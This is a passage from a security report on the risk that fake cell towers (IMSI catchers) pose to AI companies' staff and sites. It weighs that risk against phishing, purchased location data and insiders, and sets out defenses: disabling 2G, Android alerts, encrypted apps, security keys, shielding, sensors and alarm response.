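RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, including eavesdropping and wiretaps, but no fake cell towers. The closest example is a fraudulent Wi-Fi network. The omission makes sense because RAND included only attacks that could help someone reach the weights, and a list of IMSIs would help very little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain research ideas, including radio attacks on mobile devices. Their phone examples exploit flaws in Wi-Fi and Bluetooth that can let someone nearby take control of a device, whereas an IMSI catcher's basic function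 is to identify it.

The strictest proposal is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for a nonprofit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Anyone working with the most sensitive models would do so in enclosed rooms with radio shielding, wired equipment and no wireless devices. These rooms could be in data centers or in offices in places such as San Francisco. The task force consulted AI companies and acknowledges OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but cautions that this doesn't mean they endorse the draft.

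Searching for hidden microphones and keeping phones out of secure areas protect what happens inside a room but don't hide the identities of the people who enter it. A search of an office wouldn't find an IMSI catcher in a car across the street. Phones left switched on in lockers outside the secure area stay in range all day, so an observer could collect their IMSIs at any time.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends limiting who can enter buildings and computing clusters, requiring security keys, and having a dedicated team watch for unusual access. Its passage on access control doesn't discuss phones. OpenAI has introduced counterintelligence training that covers "honeypots", or romantic approaches by spies, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026).

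### Cheaper ways to get the same information

For most purposes, an attacker has easier alternatives to a fake tower, such as buying location data. Many phone apps record the phone's location and send it, with an advertising identifier, to companies that sell it. Someone interested in an office could use this data the way EFF suggested police might use it for protests.

Suppose that 30 percent of the phones in the earlier example appear in the data, with at least one record for every day they were near the office. Over 20 working days, an average staff phone would appear on 16 days and an average passing phone on 2. If the buyer kept only phones that appeared on at least 10 days, about 120 staff phones would remain, and almost certainly none of the 1,500 passing phones. That is fewer than the 205 staff phones found by three captures, but the purchased data would also show where the 120 phones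 spend the night. A home address can lead to a name, which an IMSI can't do by itself.

Real data would be patchier than this. Some phones would have only a few days of records, and the recorded position might not show which floor or neighboring building a phone was in. People who don't let apps use their location may not appear at all. A fake tower can still capture their phones, and security-conscious staff may be among the people an attacker most wants to identify.

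| Method | What it could provide | What it requires | Main drawback for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake tower | IMSIs of phones near a site | Equipment and someone to place it nearby | No names or message content; risk of arrest |
| Purchased location data | Past movements, often including home addresses | Money and a willing seller | Misses many phones |
| Phishing | Passwords and access to accounts | Names and contact details | Security keys stop much of it |
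| Spyware | Messages, files and sound from a phone | A way to infect the phone | Expensive, and updates can block it |
| Hidden microphone | Conversations in one room | Someone who can enter the room | Guards or searchers may find it |

Phishing is especially cheap because the attacker can contact hundreds of people from another country. For level 2, RAND advises dealing with the most common attacks first, for example by securing email and enforcing strong login rules. Even looking over people's shoulders can work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at companies in eight countries in which testers got sensitive information by looking in 91 percent of attempts.

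The OpenAI case also suggests that insiders deserve more attention than fake towers. The alleged device cost $14, while the commercial IMSI catcher that Oh and colleagues examined sold for $50,000. This comparison leaves out the hardest part of the microphone plan, which was having someone who could enter the room, but a company can't assume that nobody with access would take part. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, reported that researchers were calling for tighter controls on what employees can reach. Experts whom RAND consulted agreed that insiders were a major risk but disagreed widely about eavesdropping and other physical threats. Some OpenAI staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources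 say* (2026).

### When a fake tower would be worth the trouble

AI companies still have reason to take fake towers seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from US intelligence agencies. It quotes the head of Strider, a company that sells intelligence about such threats, as saying that spies target large technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Strider benefits from that belief, but the hiring suggests that AI companies share it. The $50,000 device would also be a small expense for a state. The SL5 draft assumes attackers with budgets of up to $1 billion, and $50,000 is 0.005 percent of that.

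A state could also combine several methods. Purchased data might identify a third of an office's staff, a fake tower could identify some of the others, and the state could then choose a few people to target with phishing, spyware or a personal approach. The fake tower would add the most where the state has no list of names, such as at an unmarked building, or where attendance is itself secret, such as at a meeting about a merger or a government contract.

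For an ordinary AI office, fake cell towers should probably rank below phishing, unpatched phones and insiders, which can lead directly to accounts, conversations and research. The order could be different for a site whose location or staff the company is trying to keep secret. A confirmed IMSI catcher outside an AI company would also be a reason to reconsider the ranking, but investigators would first have to rule out a fraudster sending scam texts. A suspected spy arrested in Oslo in 2023 turned out to be such a fraudster.

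## Protecting phones and sites

Several measures that protect phones from fake towers also help against phishing and spyware, which an ordinary office has more reason to worry about, and most of them cost little. Keeping staff off an observer's list is harder because no phone setting hides the IMSI on 4G. Staff have to stop their phones from transmitting before they come within range.

### Turning off 2G

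Turning off 2G on a phone prevents a fake tower from forcing the phone onto 2G, the tower's simplest way to read calls and texts. Android users have been able to turn 2G off themselves since Android 12. Android 17 also lets carriers turn it off by default for their subscribers, according to Bonné and Huang's *4 new ways Android is protecting your network connections* (2026), a Google blog post. This only protects customers of carriers that take part, so a company should ask whether its carrier does or turn 2G off on its phones itself.

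A fake 4G tower can request a phone's IMSI without downgrading the phone to 2G, so turning off 2G doesn't hide the IMSI. In the United States, where operators have closed their 2G networks, turning off 2G has almost no downside. In countries where some areas have only 2G coverage, the phone loses service in those areas, though Android still allows emergency calls over 2G.

A related option in Android 14 makes the phone refuse unencrypted connections, again with an exception for emergency calls. Google (2023) expected it to reach more phones over several years, because it depends on recent modem software. The option protects less than turning off 2G, because a phone with 2G on may still accept a broken 2G cipher.

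Lockdown Mode, which Apple built for people who might face sophisticated spyware, turns off 2G on an iPhone. Apple states that ordinary calls, plain texts and emergency calls still work. Lockdown Mode also restricts apps and web features that spyware could exploit, which is probably the larger benefit for a senior researcher. EFF notes that a phone in Lockdown Mode can't install a new configuration profile or enroll in a company's management program, though existing profiles stay in place. A company should therefore enroll phones before turning on Lockdown Mode.

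Android's nearest equivalent is Advanced Protection, a single switch that blocks 2G except for emergency calls, according to the news site Android Authority. On 1 December 2026, Google announced that organizations can turn it on by policy for phones they manage, if those phones run Android 17 and have the December update (Lee and Farafonova, *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android*, 2026). The policy doesn't cover optional "expert features" such as intrusion logging, so employees at higher risk have to turn those on themselves.

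### Android's warnings

Android 16 added a settings page for mobile network security. On a phone that supports it, the owner can turn on alerts for when the phone connects without encryption or sends its IMSI or IMEI to a network, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Mobile network security*.

According to Android Authority, the alerts weren't widely available at first because they need a modem with a particular software interface. Newer phones may support them. The settings page appears only on phones that support both the alerts and the 2G switch, so a company can easily check a phone by looking for that page. The alerts are off by default, according to the Android Open Source Project.

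An alert appears after the phone has sent its identity, so it doesn't prevent the capture. Genuine networks also request identities, for instance when a phone leaves flight mode, and Android can't tell whether a tower is real, as Android Authority explains. One alert after a flight is probably harmless, but several in an hour at a desk where the phone normally raises none are worth investigating. SlashGear's *How Android 16 Will Detect Fake Cell Towers* advises anyone who suspects a fake tower to turn the phone off or switch to flight mode.

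Until recently, an alert was easy to lose once the phone's owner dismissed it. Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 3 takes cell network security to the next level* (2026) describes a test version of Android that records each event with its time and SIM. Using these records, a security team could check whether ten phones had disclosed their identities in the same minute, which would be much stronger evidence of an IMSI catcher than a single alert. The test version's code also contains references to alerts for downgrades, jamming and location tracking, but Google may never release them.

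### Encrypted apps and sign-in keys

End-to-end encryption is the most useful protection against interception, because it works equally well whether the attacker has a fake tower, access to SS7 or access to the operator's network. CISA's *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024), written for senior officials and politicians after the Salt Typhoon hacks, advises them to use only end-to-end encrypted communications. It also tells iPhone users to turn off the setting that sends a message as an ordinary text when iMessage is unavailable. Otherwise a lost data connection could cause a private message to be sent unencrypted.

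CISA issued version 2.0 of its mobile security guidance on 24 November 2025, according to Captain Compliance's *CISA’s Fresh Mobile Security Playbook*. Two of the four additions listed in TechChannel News' *CISA updates security guidance amid growing spyware and phishing tactics* warn about attackers who get around encryption by deceiving the user. For example, someone might scan a fake QR code that links the attacker's device to their account. The attacker would then receive their new messages, so CISA advises checking the list of linked devices regularly. It also recommends disappearing messages to limit how many old messages could leak, although a company with a legal duty to keep records may not be able to use them.

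CISA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cell site simulators*, which took effect in May 2026, both recommend security keys over text codes for sign-ins. A security key holds a private key for each website and signs a fresh challenge from the site at each login. The signature covers the site's address, so a signature made on a phishing page doesn't work on the real site. No code crosses the phone network, so intercepting texts doesn't help an attacker sign in.

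Adding a key to an account doesn't disable text codes, however. CISA warns that users have to do that separately, and that some services still send codes when a user recovers an account. A company also has to buy spare keys and help people who lose theirs.

CISA advises against personal VPNs, which route traffic through another company's servers, because they move the risk from the internet provider to the VPN provider. A VPN also can't hide an IMSI, since the phone sends it before it connects to the internet.

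The Canadian guidance deals with fake towers more directly than CISA's 2024 version, which gives Android users no advice on 2G. The Canadian Centre tells everyone to disable 2G if their phone allows it.

### Flight mode and shielding bags

In flight mode a phone stops transmitting to cell towers, so neither a fake tower nor a passive receiver can collect its IMSI. EFF recommends flight mode against "tower dumps", in which police obtain a list of every phone that connected to a tower. For people at especially high risk, it suggests a Faraday bag, a pouch that blocks radio signals. Unlike flight mode, which depends on the phone's software, the bag works even if spyware has tampered with the phone's settings.

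A phone in a signal-blocking bag keeps searching for a network, which drains its battery, and a worn seal can let signals through. Calling the phone is a simple test. If it rings, the bag has failed, but in a place with a weak signal it may not ring even if the bag leaks.

Timing matters more than the choice between a shielding bag and flight mode. A phone taken out of its bag at the owner's desk will probably register with a cell network within seconds. Flight mode may leave Wi-Fi and Bluetooth on, and nearby receivers can use those signals to recognize the phone.

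### Phone rules at a site

US rules for classified rooms protect what people say and do inside. The strictest apply to Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), which the government accredits for intelligence material. Under Intelligence Community Directive 705 and its technical specifications, personal phones normally stay outside, though the responsible officials can approve exceptions. Whether a SCIF has radio shielding depends on an assessment of the site. The Pentagon's 2018 policy bans mobile devices from rooms where staff handle classified information but allows them in common areas.

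Because phones in lockers still communicate with towers, these rules do little to hide who came to work. A company that copies them for its most sensitive meetings should put the lockers outside the room and out of earshot, in case spyware is using a phone's microphone to listen. It should also give staff a landline number for family emergencies and a way to log in without their phones.

Shielded lockers reduce a phone's exposure by an amount that depends on when the IMSI catcher is running. Suppose someone arrives at 9:00 and leaves at 17:30, and an IMSI catcher runs for one hour, starting at a random time between 7:00 and 18:00. A phone in an ordinary locker is in range all day, so it is exposed if the catcher starts between 8:00 and 17:30, which is 570 of the 660 possible minutes, or 86 percent. A phone in a shielded locker is exposed for perhaps five minutes at each end of the day. The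 catcher would overlap with each of those periods if it started within a particular 65-minute window, so the chance of exposure falls to 130 ÷ 660, or about 20 percent.

An observer who knows the office's hours can catch phones as staff arrive, before they reach the lockers. Lockers work best with a rule that everyone, including cleaners and contractors, switches their phone to flight mode before getting near the building. Staff would have to give up maps, calls and messages for the last part of the journey, and many would forget. Few companies would find that worthwhile unless the site or the identities of its staff are secret.

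Separate travel phones make it harder to link an office to the places its staff visit. If an employee leaves the usual phone at home and takes another with its own SIM, the IMSI collected outside the office won't turn up at a supplier's building or a foreign airport. Carrying both phones defeats the purpose, because the two IMSIs will keep appearing together. Lending one travel phone to several employees in turn is also a problem, since its IMSI will connect their trips. A new SIM for each trip avoids that, although the handset's IMEI stays the same. A travel phone also holds less data for a thief or spyware to take. The company has to pay for the phone and prepare it, and the employee has to manage without the usual apps.

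Restrictions on work phones can also push people toward less secure alternatives. The DHS inspector general found that Secret Service agents routinely used personal phones for work, even during protective operations, because their government phones lacked important features (DiMolfetta, *Secret Service phone security lapses put US officials at risk*, 2026). If agents who guard the president do this, researchers with deadlines probably will too, so work phones need to be good enough that staff use them.

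### Surveys, sensors and the operator

Staff can't recognize an unfamiliar cell without a record of the cells normally received at the site. A baseline survey lists the cells that phones receive at several points around the building over at least two weeks, including nights and weekends. It should also list the building's indoor antennas and any private network. An IMSI catcher already running during the survey would be recorded as normal, so the company should ask the mobile operators to confirm which cells are theirs. The company will need to repeat the survey after construction work or a network upgrade.

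Fixed sensors then look for changes. Their position matters because fake towers vary greatly in range. The commercial device that Oh and colleagues examined reached only 2 to 10 meters without an amplifier, so someone using it that way would have to bring it into the lobby or a neighboring café, where a rooftop sensor might miss it. A company that can afford only one sensor should probably put it at reception. Sensors can't detect passive receivers, and someone has to check their alarms, most of which will be false. EFF recommends asking a lawyer whether running a detector is legal in the country concerned.

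Operators can also help by monitoring for abnormal registration patterns and using direction-finding equipment to help police seize devices, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends. SK Telecom, a major Korean carrier, is testing its defenses by working with Oh and colleagues on experiments with their adjustable fake base station.

A company with several hundred phone contracts can ask its operator for a named contact who will answer on the day of an alarm. It can also ask whether its SIMs conceal subscriber identities on standalone 5G. Old cards may not, as Lasierra and colleagues found when they tested a SIM from 2010, but replacing them is cheap.

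### Changes only operators can make

An operator that stops using the null scheme has to run the system that decrypts SUCIs and make sure every SIM holds the operator's public key. The protection still ends when a phone moves to 4G. A phone that refused 4G as well would be safer, but it would lose service wherever its operator hadn't built standalone 5G.

According to Lasierra and colleagues, 3GPP has proposed stronger ways to generate and refresh temporary identifiers, but these remain optional. One of the three operators they studied already seems to choose its identifiers at random, so the obstacle is probably operators' priorities more than the technology. Changing identifiers more often would also increase signalling traffic.

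Shutting down a 2G network ends the real 2G calls that someone could overhear, but phones may still connect to a fake 2G cell unless the operator also uses the default setting that Android 17 offers. The main drawback is for old equipment that can't use newer networks, such as some burglar alarms, electricity meters and lift telephones. Many European cars also rely on 2G or 3G to call for help automatically after a crash.

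### Signed broadcasts

If towers signed their broadcasts, a phone could reject a fake cell before connecting to it. The operator would keep a private signing key and give phones the matching public key. The tower would attach a signature covering its broadcast and the current time, and the phone would check the signature and the time before considering the cell.

3GPP has studied this idea for years without adopting it for 5G, partly because operators would have to manage keys and synchronize clocks across many networks.

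Signature size is another difficulty. 5G limits each system information message to 2,976 bits, or 372 bytes. A common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, about 17 percent of that. A quantum computer could eventually forge such signatures, so a new standard would probably need quantum-resistant signatures. The smallest version of ML-DSA, the main US standard for these, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, more than six times the limit. The tower would have to spread each signature over several messages, and phones would have to listen for longer.

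Even an unforgeable signature wouldn't stop an attacker from receiving a genuine broadcast and immediately retransmitting it at higher power. The time check catches old recordings, but a copy delayed by a few milliseconds would pass. The network would also have to sign its later identity requests and refusals, or the phone would still obey fake ones from the attacker.

A phone that refuses unsigned cells may have no service in a country whose operators haven't upgraded, but if it accepts them, an attacker can simply leave out the signature or imitate a 4G tower. Signing would give full protection only after operators had upgraded nearly every network and people had replaced their old phones. It is therefore reasonable to build signing into 6G from the start, but much less attractive to add it to 5G. These objections are weaker for a single operator's customers on their home network, because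 their phones could learn that every genuine cell there has a signature.

### Responding to an alarm

A sensor in an office lobby might raise an alarm when an unfamiliar cell requests phones' identities and then refuses to connect them.

The person on duty saves the recording before restarting or updating anything, and notes the time, the sensor's position and its software version. Staff in sensitive meetings switch their phones to flight mode. The sensor and a test phone with no personal data stay on, because a suspicious cell may send little worth recording if no phone responds to it.

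The team then checks for ordinary explanations. It compares the cell with the baseline, asks the building's managers whether anyone is working on the indoor antennas, and asks the operator whether the cell is genuine and whether the network had a fault that morning. Someone should also ask staff whether they have just received a strange text. If thirty people got the same message from a bank at 8:50, the device is probably an SMS blaster, and the team urgently needs to warn people not to tap the link. The Canadian guidance asks people to forward such texts to 7726.

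If nothing explains the alarm, the team needs a second method that could not be wrong for the same reason. It could measure the signal's direction from two places, or repeat the recording at 8:50 the next day. If a different detector gives no alarm, the first alarm could still be real, because all seven detectors that Oh and colleagues tested had gaps in what they could detect.

The team shouldn't wait until it is certain to tell the operator, which may be able to see the effects on other customers. In the United States, the FBI investigates suspected foreign spying and the FCC handles unauthorized transmitters. CISA also takes reports, and asks for the date, time and place, the type of activity and equipment, the number of people affected, and a contact. The report should describe what the sensor recorded and leave investigators to determine who was responsible.

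Guards shouldn't confront a driver or open a vehicle. The equipment may belong to police with a warrant, and a criminal who realizes he has been noticed could wipe the device or leave. The company may never learn the outcome, but it should keep the file because a similar alarm later would make both incidents more informative.

### Why a company can't use a jammer

A jammer drowns out radio signals with noise. It would stop phones from connecting to a fake tower, but also to every real tower nearby, even for emergency calls. The US Communications Act prohibits willful interference with licensed radio communications, and federal law also bans selling or using jammers, even in a company's own building.

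The FCC enforces the ban on jammers. In 2016 it fined a Florida man $48,000 for using one in his car to stop other drivers from talking on their phones. A mobile carrier had noticed that its towers along his commute lost service at the same times each day. Transmitting a counterfeit cell to lure phones away from the suspicious one would also require a license that the company doesn't have.

Shielding a room is different because it transmits nothing. It does block calls for help, so the room needs a wired telephone.

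### Which measures help against which threat

| Measure | Identity capture | Location tracking | Interception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning off 2G, including through Lockdown Mode or Advanced Protection | No | No | Stops fake 2G towers from reading calls and texts |
| Android's alerts | Warn after the capture | Repeated alerts may be a sign of it | Warn if the connection is unencrypted |
| End-to-end encrypted apps | No | No | Protect content unless the phone is infected or the attacker has linked a device |
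| Security keys for sign-in | No | No | Make stolen text codes useless for that account, if text codes are disabled |
| Flight mode or a shielding bag, used before arrival | Yes, until the phone reconnects | Yes, for cellular signals | Yes, because the phone sends nothing over the cellular network |
| Phone-free rooms with lockers outside | No; shielded lockers shorten the exposure | No; shielded lockers shorten the exposure | Stop an infected phone from recording the room |
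| Separate travel phone | No, but the captured IMSI isn't the usual one | Breaks the link between office and trips | Limits what an attacker can take |
| Fixed sensors | Can reveal active devices | Can reveal active devices | Can reveal active devices |
| SUCI without the null scheme | Yes, on standalone 5G only | Partly; an attacker can still test for a known subscriber | No |
| Random temporary identifiers | No | Make it harder to follow a phone | No |
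| Signed broadcasts, if 3GPP adopted them | Partly; an attacker could retransmit genuine ones | Partly, for the same reason | Would block simple fake towers if every generation used them |
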